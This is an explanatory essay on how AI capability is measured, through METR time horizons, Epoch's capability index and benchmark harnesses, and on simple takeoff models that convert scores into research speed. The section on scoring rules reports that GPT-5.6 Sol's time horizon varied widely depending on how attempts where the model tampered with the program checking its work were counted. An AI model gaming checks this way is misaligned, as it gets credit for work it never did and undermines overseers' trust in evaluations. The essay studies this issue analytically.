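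Lewis gives 50 percent horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in January 2026, then corrected its analysis in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

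METR can locate the 50 percent point well only if it has enough tasks that the model often fails. Once a model completes nearly everything in the suite, the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks. Epoch has the same problem with benchmarks on which every model scores low. No model does well on the newest benchmarks yet, so almost all their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

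### Two graphs of the same progress

The best score on Epoch's index rises roughly linearly over time, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. People cite the first graph as evidence of steady progress and the second as evidence of an approaching explosion. In an essay published in August 2026, while he was a contractor for Forethought, Lewis argues that they are essentially the same graph with different vertical axes.

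Ho and colleagues had already found a formula that connects the two. They fitted it to about 60 percent of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A model's horizon in minutes is about *e* to the power (3.69 × ability − 4.58). The table applies this formula to four models.

| Model | Ability (original Epoch scale) | Horizon given by the formula |
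|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 is larger than the step from o1 to GPT-5 in ability (0.47 against 0.37) but much smaller in minutes of time horizon (38 against 135). Epoch AI's *FAQ* estimates that when the current index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

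The exponential also appears without using Epoch's work. Lewis points out that the share of METR's tasks that each model completes rises over time in much the same way as the logarithm of the horizon. Each additional 6 percentage points goes with about one doubling of the horizon, so a model that completes 60 percent of the tasks has a horizon about 32 times as long as one that completes 30 percent.

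Suppose a suite's tasks range from one second to 36 hours, with equal numbers of tasks in each of the 17 doublings of length. Each time a model's horizon doubles, it can handle about another seventeenth of the suite, or 6 percent. Steady gains in the score then have to appear as exponential gains in the horizon.

The exponential trend is still real. The tasks take people those lengths of time, and METR found that AI systems' success is related to human time, which might not have been the case. But we still have to decide whether hours or doublings are the better measure of ability.

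Lewis favours doublings because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets steadily harder. A mathematics doctoral student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, but he doubts that she is hundreds of times better at mathematics. Psychologists who study response times also commonly use models in which ability multiplies or divides the time a person takes. If this is right, hours are an exponential of ability, and their logarithm is closer to ability itself.

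A task's measured length depends on who is timed doing it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its other human testers on tasks taken from METR's codebase. A "two-hour task" might take better testers one hour and worse testers four. If changing the testers multiplies every task time by the same factor, all the horizons move up or down, but the doubling time stays the same.

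### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Lewis's best-known example assumes that ability is proportional to the time horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon is 426 minutes longer than Opus 4.5's, which was 293 minutes. On that assumption, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

The figures for these models are uncertain, and at 80 percent reliability the update adds only 40 percent as much as all earlier progress. But the same thing had happened one step earlier, when Opus 4.5 added more to the horizon than Opus 4.1 had in total. It must keep happening on any exponential curve. If a quantity doubles every six months, it grows by more than its previous total in any period slightly longer than that.

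That property alone can't show that the horizon is the wrong measure. Each doubling of the number of transistors on the best chips added more transistors than all the earlier doublings together, and we don't conclude that engineers miscounted them. But someone who thinks that Opus 4.6 was an ordinary update can't also treat an hour of horizon as a fixed amount of ability. Multiplying the horizon by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't remove the conflict, because the relative sizes of the steps stay the same.

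On a logarithmic scale instead, the update is about 1.3 doublings, which sounds much less dramatic. METR's graph also becomes a nearly straight line, like Epoch's.

### The curve behind the intervals

If every point on Epoch's scale represented the same amount of ability, we could use that scale instead of hours. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about may not be linear in these points.

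Lewis denies that the intervals have this meaning. He compares the index to IQ, for which testers rank people's scores and then spread the ranks along a bell curve. The 15 points from 85 to 100 equal the 15 points from 130 to 145 because the testers chose that curve. The intervals in Epoch's index likewise depend on the choice of a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve makes the step from 50 to 73 percent as large as the step from 73 to 88. Michell made the same complaint about human tests.

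Epoch found that a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent fits the data about as well as the logistic curve. One explained 86.4 percent of the variation and the other 86.8 percent. Lewis considers this ambiguity a fairly small problem, because a different curve would change the gaps between individual models but probably not the overall trend. He notes that even replacing every score with the model's rank changes little, since the ranks and scores have a correlation of 0.97.

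A scale based on ranks can look reasonable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose one laboratory has a much better model than anyone else. If it releases only that model, the top rank rises by one. If it releases a hundred versions, each slightly better than the last and ending with that model, the top rank rises by a hundred, even though the final model is the same.

Benchmarks could distort the index in a similar way, because their designers choose questions that some current models answer correctly and others don't. If progress slowed and designers responded with tests that detect smaller differences, scores on each new test might rise as fast as before.

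Epoch's fit can in principle correct for this, since each benchmark has its own slope, but only by assuming that all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should share a shape. Without that assumption, the fit would give only a ranking.

Many users thought the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but early estimates on Epoch's index made the second possibly twice as large as the first. Ho and colleagues suggested that people had become used to the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the estimate for GPT-3 was unreliable because few benchmarks covered it. Both explanations are plausible, but if we trust the index over people's impressions whenever they disagree, it isn't clear what "equally impressive" means.

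### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The question of units affects one of the main findings from both measures, that progress sped up in 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grows 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, and METR's time horizons show a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Because the index comes from dozens of benchmarks and the horizons from timed tasks, the two results seem to confirm each other.

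Lewis suggests both could have the same fault. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning appeared at the same time as reasoning models, which do best at those tasks. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the index began to depend more on reasoning just as models improved at it, general ability would appear to accelerate even if only one part of it had.

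METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. About a quarter are very short single actions, and most of the others are longer jobs made of many actions. As with the ten-digit sums, a small improvement in each action makes a large difference to a long job. The raw score starts to rise faster roughly where models have mastered the short tasks and begin to improve on the longer ones.

One result supports his suspicion about the join. Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks, and changing those failures to successes lowers its 50 percent horizon by about a quarter, even though a measure of ability should not fall when a model gets more answers right. This happens because METR fits a single curve to all of a model's results. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve is steeper and reaches 50 percent at a shorter task length, although the 80 percent horizon gets longer.

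This evidence doesn't prove that the acceleration was an artefact, and Lewis calls it far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may have steeper slopes, and Epoch's fit may have allowed for them correctly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several of four measures, but not in WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch also warned that progress might have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check, which is compatible with Lewis's account.

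A more direct test would score each model using only benchmarks that existed before it. Lewis did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks, because so few scores would remain that noise might hide an acceleration. The existing test can instead detect accelerations that did not occur. When Ho and colleagues applied their method for detecting accelerations to simulated data that contained none, it found one 38 percent of the time on average.

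### Uses that survive the objections

Readers of the essay disagreed about how much it undermined the two measures. One commenter claimed that basically everyone who works on them agrees with Lewis. Another thought he had invented a conflict, since the two graphs differ only as Elo and ExpElo do. That is correct, but it doesn't show which of the two is linear in ability.

A third commenter objected that even temperature is less straightforward than Lewis supposed, because one could insist that the step from 10 to 100 kelvin is as large as the step from 100 to 1,000. Lewis's account of thermometers gives a partial answer. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, but both expand almost in proportion to temperature, so early thermometers roughly agreed, and a theory could eventually correct them. Measures of AI produce curves with different shapes, and no comparable theory exists.

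In the meantime, the index is useful for ranking models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It also predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, explaining 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The index can also express a gap between models as time. The top ten models in the 2025 data lay within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was perhaps four or five months behind the first.

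A single number hides differences between models. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models often showed the opposite pattern. The number also depends on how Epoch divides up the tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even with the same questions.

A time horizon is easier to understand than an index score, because we know roughly what an afternoon's work involves. Others can also check it by timing people on new tasks of the same kind. It is less clear how far it extends to other work. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether one unit of time can cover both figuring out how electromagnetism works and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as contrived and METR's group of human testers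 as small and biased.

METR has often warned that its tasks are tidier than real work. Lewis notes that time horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20 percent loss to a 20 percent gain. He thinks economic measures such as revenue are perhaps the least bad option, because they already measure something people care about. But they arrive late and depend on prices and competition as well as on what the systems can do. A commenter observed that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

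### One model, several scores

A score depends on how a model is tested as well as on the model itself, though so far we have treated it as a property of the model. People test a model inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. They also decide how long it may work and what counts as success.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task.

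The best score in March had been 0.5 percent. The advance from there to 62.7 is much larger in percentage points than the difference between the two harnesses, but slightly smaller on a logistic scale, at 5.8 log-odds units against 6.4. On that scale, changing the software around one model would count for more than half a year of progress by the whole industry. Much of the gap between the harnesses comes from the last fraction of a percent, since it would fall to 4.1 if the higher score were 99 instead of 99.9.

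The foundation is right that a standard harness makes for a fair comparison between models, but a company that wants a task done will use the best harness it has. Epoch's index mixes the two approaches. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that the outside results they used generally didn't come from the same harness for every model. A model could therefore score higher because someone tried harder to get a good result from it.

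Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust, and the two larger ones far exceed the 16 hours beyond which its suite becomes unreliable.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, that gap is a year and a half of progress. At Epoch's rough rate of 5 points per doubling, it is about 23 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

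Choosing a rule is difficult because when a model tampers with the program that checks its work, we don't know whether it could have completed the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's skill, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model never did. Leaving the attempt out assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do, but it may well cheat mostly on those it can't. None of the three resulting figures includes the time someone who gave the model a week's work would have to spend checking that the work was really done.

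## What happens when a prediction score is put into a takeoff model?

To build a takeoff model, we need to know how much faster AI research goes when the systems doing it get better. A log loss, an index score or a time horizon doesn't contain that information, so whoever builds the model has to assume it. A model with only two equations shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption.

### Roth's two equations

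The computer scientist Aaron Roth wrote down what he called an "extremely simple toy model" to check the claim that a self-improving AI system would become exponentially more intelligent. Let *R* be the total amount of AI research done so far and *I* the intelligence of the current system. Research accumulates at a rate equal to intelligence:

d*R*/d*t* = *I*.

Intelligence in turn depends on the research done so far:

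*I* = *R*^*a*.

The exponent *a* describes the returns to research. If *a* is 1, doubling the accumulated research doubles intelligence. If *a* is 1/2, it takes four times as much research to double intelligence.

Putting the second equation into the first gives d*R*/d*t* = *R*^*a*. If *R* starts at 1 and *a* is anything other than 1, the solution is

*R* = (1 + (1 − *a*)*t*)^(1/(1 − *a*)).

With *a* = 1/2, *R* is (1 + *t*/2)², so intelligence is 1 + *t*/2 and rises linearly. With *a* = 2/3, intelligence grows as the square of time. Every positive value of *a* below 1 gives polynomial growth, which any exponential eventually overtakes. With *a* = 1, research and intelligence both grow as *e*^*t*. When *a* is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/(*a* − 1), and *R* goes to infinity there. With *a* = 2, for example, *R* is 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity at time 1.

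Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. He discussed the values above 1 only in a postscript.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that *a* = 1 is not an extreme case. In his experience, a clever trick more often raises efficiency by 10 percent than by a fixed amount. Suppose the first trick takes ten days to find, each trick makes research 10 percent faster, and all tricks take the same amount of research. The second trick then takes 9.1 days, the third takes 8.3, and an infinite series of tricks takes 110 days in total.

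This can hold despite some diminishing returns. If each trick takes 5 percent more research to find than the last, *a* is still close to 2 in the long run. If each takes 10 percent more, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and *a* is 1. If each takes 21 percent more, *a* is 1/2. Christiano also pointed to semiconductors, where research spending and output have both grown exponentially, but output has grown faster, which suggests an *a* above 1. Roth accepted that multiplicative gains make strong feedback more plausible, and said he hadn't thought of it.

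### What is *I*?

Another commenter objected that the analysis means little if nobody has defined the scale of intelligence. If *I* grows exponentially, the logarithm of *I* is also a measure of intelligence, and it grows linearly.

A monotone rescaling can change the shape of any growth curve, but in Roth's model the first equation already defines *I* as research speed. If we instead call *J* = ln *I* the system's intelligence, that equation becomes d*R*/d*t* = *e*^*J*. *J* grows more slowly than *I*, but *R* follows exactly the same path, so the research forecast doesn't change.

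Two sceptics used the same equation but applied the word "intelligence" to different quantities in it. In Felten's model for CITP, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Roth considered a case with severely diminishing returns, in which intelligence, *I*, is the logarithm of *R*. *R* then grows at a rate equal to its own logarithm, as intelligence does in Felten's model. If we set the constants to 1, Felten's intelligence reaches about 15 million after a million units of time, while Roth's, which is the logarithm of that number, is still below 17.

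Defining *I* as research speed requires a unit of research. If *R* counts discoveries, we have to decide when two discoveries are equally large. Counting effort is easier. One unit of *R* could be the work that a particular team of human researchers does in a year. *I* would then be the number of such teams that the AI systems could replace, which is on a ratio scale.

This works as long as AI systems do the same research as people, only faster or more cheaply. If a system produces an idea that no number of ordinary teams would have produced, we can't express its contribution as a number of teams.

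A prediction score has no such connection to research. If one system's loss on a page of text is 0.3 bits lower than another's, we can't tell from that how many teams either could replace. To use the score in Roth's first equation, we need a conversion function that gives the research speed for each score.

### One score and four conversion functions

Suppose that a system's excess loss on some prediction task depends on the research done so far as

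*L* = *R*^(−0.1),

and that *R* is 1 at the start. Excess loss is therefore also 1 at the start, and it takes 1,024 times as much research to halve it. These numbers are invented, but a power law like this is similar to the ones that researchers fit to language models.

We can try four conversion functions for research speed: *L*^(−5), *L*^(−10), *L*^(−20) and 2 − *L*. The first three are Roth's model with *a* equal to 1/2, 1 and 2. All four start at a speed of 1 and make research faster as the loss falls, so they rank systems in the same order.

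| Research speed | In terms of *R* | *R* at time 0.9 | Excess loss at time 0.9 | Time until excess loss halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L*^(−5) | √*R* | 2.1 | 0.93 | 62 |
| *L*^(−10) | *R* | 2.5 | 0.91 | 6.9 |
| *L*^(−20) | *R*² | 10 | 0.79 | 0.999 |
| 2 − *L* | 2 − *R*^(−0.1) | 1.9 | 0.94 | about 710 |

Under the third conversion, *R* goes to infinity at time 1. Under the fourth, research speed never exceeds 2, because the loss can't fall below zero. Halving a laboratory's excess loss from its starting value multiplies its research speed by 32 under the first conversion, about a thousand under the second, about a million under the third, and 1.5 under the fourth.

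The relation between research and score is the same in every row, so knowing exactly how much each unit of research improves the score is not enough to tell whether to expect an explosion.

Early scores wouldn't help much either, because at time 0.1 the excess loss is 0.990 to three decimal places in all four cases. The differences become obvious only later, and in the third case most of the change comes just before time 1.

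### When the score stays finite

A score with an upper limit can't go to infinity, whatever happens to research. In the third case, one such score is the share of the original excess loss that the systems have eliminated, 1 − *L*. It is 21 percent at time 0.9, 37 percent at time 0.99 and 50 percent at time 0.999, and it reaches 100 percent at time 1, when *R* becomes infinite. A reader who saw only the percentages would see a test approaching its ceiling, as many benchmarks have done.

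The opposite mistake is also possible if we report 1/*L*, which has no upper limit. A forecaster who learns the bent coin's true bias from a friend reduces her excess loss to zero, so her score on this scale becomes infinite even if nothing else in the world changes.

Toby Ord illustrates this kind of infinity in his 2026 analysis for Forethought with a machine's mean time between failures, a measure of reliability. If the machine becomes perfect on some date, its mean time between failures goes to infinity, but the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 percent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from how one chooses to measure something. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at a black hole's event horizon disappears under a different choice of coordinates.

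Ord thinks METR's time horizon is similar to a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could do the kinds of tasks in the suite perfectly, however long they were. Such a system might still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas, and other systems might do the same tasks with much less computing power.

Many changes of scale, however, preserve an explosion. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one goes to infinity by a certain date, the other does too. We can therefore ask whether there will be a singularity without choosing between them, but we have to choose one to say whether growth is linear or exponential.

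To find out whether research reaches infinity in a finite time, we can add up the time each doubling of *R* takes. If research speed equals *R*, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, so the total has no limit. If the speed is *R*², the doublings starting from *R* = 1 take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Forethought gives *R* log *R* as an example of a speed in the narrow band between these cases. With natural logarithms, the doubling from 2 to 4 takes 0.69 units, the next 0.41 and the next 0.29. The doublings shorten so slowly that their total still has no limit, so *R* grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

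These calculations assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to train a system before it can use it. Ord calls the length of one cycle of training and research the "generation time", and shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

The third case, where speed is *R*², shows the effect. Suppose the laboratory replaces its AI system only every 0.1 units of time and does research at a constant speed in between. *R* is then 4.3 at time 0.9 instead of 10, and 6.1 at time 1 instead of infinity. But *R* still grows quickly, passing 50 at time 1.3 and 16,000 at time 1.5, so the fact that it never reaches infinity would do little to reassure anyone worried about keeping control of the process.

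### How others manage without a unit

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can at least rank intelligences. If one system is better at proofs and another at experiments, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. Measuring research speed in a particular laboratory avoids this problem, since speeds can always be ranked, but the result applies only to that laboratory's mix of work.

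Writers on takeoff have dealt with the missing unit of intelligence in several ways, and some have left it unspecified. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of part of Nick Bostrom's book, we can model the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter.

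Recalcitrance then depends on the scale we use for intelligence. If a constant effort adds one point a year, recalcitrance is constant. If we rescore the same systems so that each year's score is double the last, recalcitrance halves every year. People who disagree about whether recalcitrance is rising or falling may therefore be disagreeing partly about the scale.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make the argument depend less on intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he notes that we could replace general intelligence with a narrower capacity that amplifies itself, such as the ability to design AI systems. If other capacities we care about are correlated with this one, they should increase too.

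This lets people accept the argument even if they disagree about intelligence. But a correlation may show only that two capacities rise together, not how fast the second one rises. If the ability to design AI systems goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, skill in medicine might go from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The two are strongly correlated, but only the first grows explosively. Estimating the second capacity from the first requires another conversion function.

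In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compares cognitive reinvestment to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one further neutron. Nobody can count units of thought the way physicists count neutrons, so he looks for indirect evidence. Because our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, he infers that the benefits of extra brain tissue continued to outweigh its drawbacks.

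That evidence has a unit of sorts, because natural selection depends on how many offspring survive. It supports the view that returns on larger brains didn't collapse. It is much weaker evidence about the returns on improved AI systems, since there is no known way to convert numbers of surviving offspring into research speed.

Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence suggests modeling speed alone, which is easier. Ray Solomonoff did this in 1985, as Ord recounts for Forethought. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If AI researchers running on those computers take over, each doubling of speed also halves the time until the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

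We can say that one computer is twice as fast as another without knowing anything about intelligence, so this model has all the units it needs. It leaves out any improvement in the quality of the researchers' ideas. It also assumes that each doubling of computer speed takes the same amount of research, although doublings have required more and more.

### Counting doublings of efficiency

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drop that last assumption in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They measure software progress in doublings of efficiency, where one doubling means the same computing power can do twice as much work. They then ask how many times efficiency doubles each time the research put into it doubles. If it doubles more than once, and AI systems do the research, progress accelerates even without more chips.

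The economics behind this comes from a growth model by Charles Jones, which Forethought sets out as

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1 − β).

Here *A* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour (not excess loss, as it was above) and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 to allow for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β is positive because progress gets harder as people use up the easier ideas.

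If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, because software that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as many researchers. With computing power held constant, *L* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(1 + λ − β).

Efficiency goes to infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is explosive. If we swap the two numbers, the exponent is 0.8 and efficiency grows only as the fifth power of time. If λ is 1, the model is the same as Roth's with *a* = 1/β.

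The units are clear because the model counts copies of a researcher, but 2,000 copies are no more intelligent than 1,000. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also use their time to make themselves smarter if that were more productive.

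He also doubts that unlimited efficiency would make a system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If no program can check the answers, more computing power may not help, and the system could remain worse than a person at some tasks.

Some people count doublings for a different reason. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that the logarithm of effective computing power is the natural scale for AI performance because it gives a simpler description. Benchmark scores plotted against this logarithm form symmetrical S-shaped curves of about the same width. When the scores are plotted against computing power itself, the curves are lopsided, and their width is roughly proportional to the amount of computing power.

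A scale that makes benchmarks easy to describe may be the right one for tracking them, but it doesn't determine how fast research goes at each point. Suppose we define intelligence as the base-10 logarithm of effective computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power then adds one point, but it also gives a laboratory ten times as many AI researchers, so the number of researchers grows exponentially with intelligence. Intelligence could therefore rise in small, regular steps while research sped up enormously.

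### How well do these answer Thorstad?

Thorstad asked for a specified quantity and for evidence that its growth would have the predicted effects. The efficiency models meet the first requirement. They also meet part of the second, because doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research labour by definition. They don't show whether a large amount of AI labour would have the wider effects that people associate with superintelligence.

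He also argues that growth will slow because good ideas get harder to find, but the models already include this effect as β. Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they outweigh the growth in research labour, which requires β to be at least as large as λ. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is above zero, so we need estimates of both β and λ to tell whether an explosion is ruled out.

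Ord's result about similar measures also answers part of the objection. If intelligence goes to infinity on one scale, it does so on every similar scale, so predicting a singularity doesn't always require a precise unit. This reply is of limited use, because almost nobody expects any real quantity to go to infinity. Ord expects growth to reach some limit first, such as a minimum generation time. The size of the units still matters when predicting how far growth will go before it stops.

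A defender of the intelligence explosion could answer that the growth only needs to go far enough. As Forethought observes, a hyperbola might describe growth well for only a short time but over a very large range of capabilities. That seems right for efficiency, where a thousandfold gain has a clear meaning. Thorstad's original question remains for intelligence, since nobody has said what a thousandfold gain in it would be.

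### Measuring research speed

The most direct way to find a conversion function is to measure how fast research goes with AI systems of different abilities. A laboratory could give comparable projects to teams with different models, record how long each team takes, and plot speed against each model's prediction score.

Anthropic uses a factor of two as its yardstick for research acceleration, meaning that one year brings as much progress as would otherwise have taken two. This is a good measure because it is a ratio of times. If we knew which systems people would have built without AI help, and when, we could compare dates without assigning numbers to the systems.

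We don't know how fast progress would have been without AI help, so we have to extend the earlier trend, and the result depends on the scale we use. Suppose the time horizon of the best system rose from one hour to two in a year without AI help, then from two hours to eight in the following year with it. That second year contains two years of progress if we extend the old trend in doublings, but six if we extend it in hours.

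Anthropic's latest published figure, from September 2026, measures a share of work rather than speed. The company reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

Converting a share of the work into a speed requires further assumptions. Suppose the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the time and now takes none, while the other 74 percent takes as long as before. The whole then takes 74 percent as long, so research is 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the speed of research. Going from 50 to 75 percent would double it again, and so would going from 98 to 99 percent.

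The true acceleration could be higher than 1.35, because Claude may also help with work that people lead. It could be lower if Claude takes a long time, if people spend time correcting it, or if it mostly runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running. A rise from 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is a large change in how the company works, but it isn't enough to determine how much faster the company's research has become.

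Even an accurate measurement of research speed might not settle whether growth is polynomial or reaches infinity in finite time. In Roth's model, the exponent *a* depends on how much research speed rises when accumulated research doubles. If speed rises by a factor of 1.9, *a* is 0.93 and growth is polynomial. If it rises by a factor of 2.1, *a* is 1.07 and research goes to infinity at about time 14. By time 5, *R* is about 70 in the first case and 475 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to measure research speed to within about 5 percent, and METR's estimates of how AI affects software engineers' productivity have varied by much more than that.

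This calculation no longer uses the prediction score. We need to know how research speed changes with accumulated research, and if we can measure that directly, we don't need the systems' scores. The score would still be useful if measuring research speed took a year and measuring the score took an afternoon. A laboratory could then estimate the conversion function from a few year-long experiments and use the score to judge each new system before anyone had done research with it.

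That requires the conversion function to stay the same for systems better than any in the experiments. Forethought warns that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on how research speed changes as systems keep improving beyond that range. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. If the rate kept rising by 10 points a month, growth would never reach infinity in a finite time, even though the first three months look like the start of a singularity.

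A bottleneck could also appear outside the measured range. Under the third conversion function, research speed is *R*² and *R* goes to infinity at time 1. If the laboratory's experiments could never run more than three times as fast as they did at the start, however good its AI systems became, every measurement of the score and of research speed until time 0.42 would be the same as without this limit. After that, research would continue at a constant speed, and *R* would be 3.5 at time 1.
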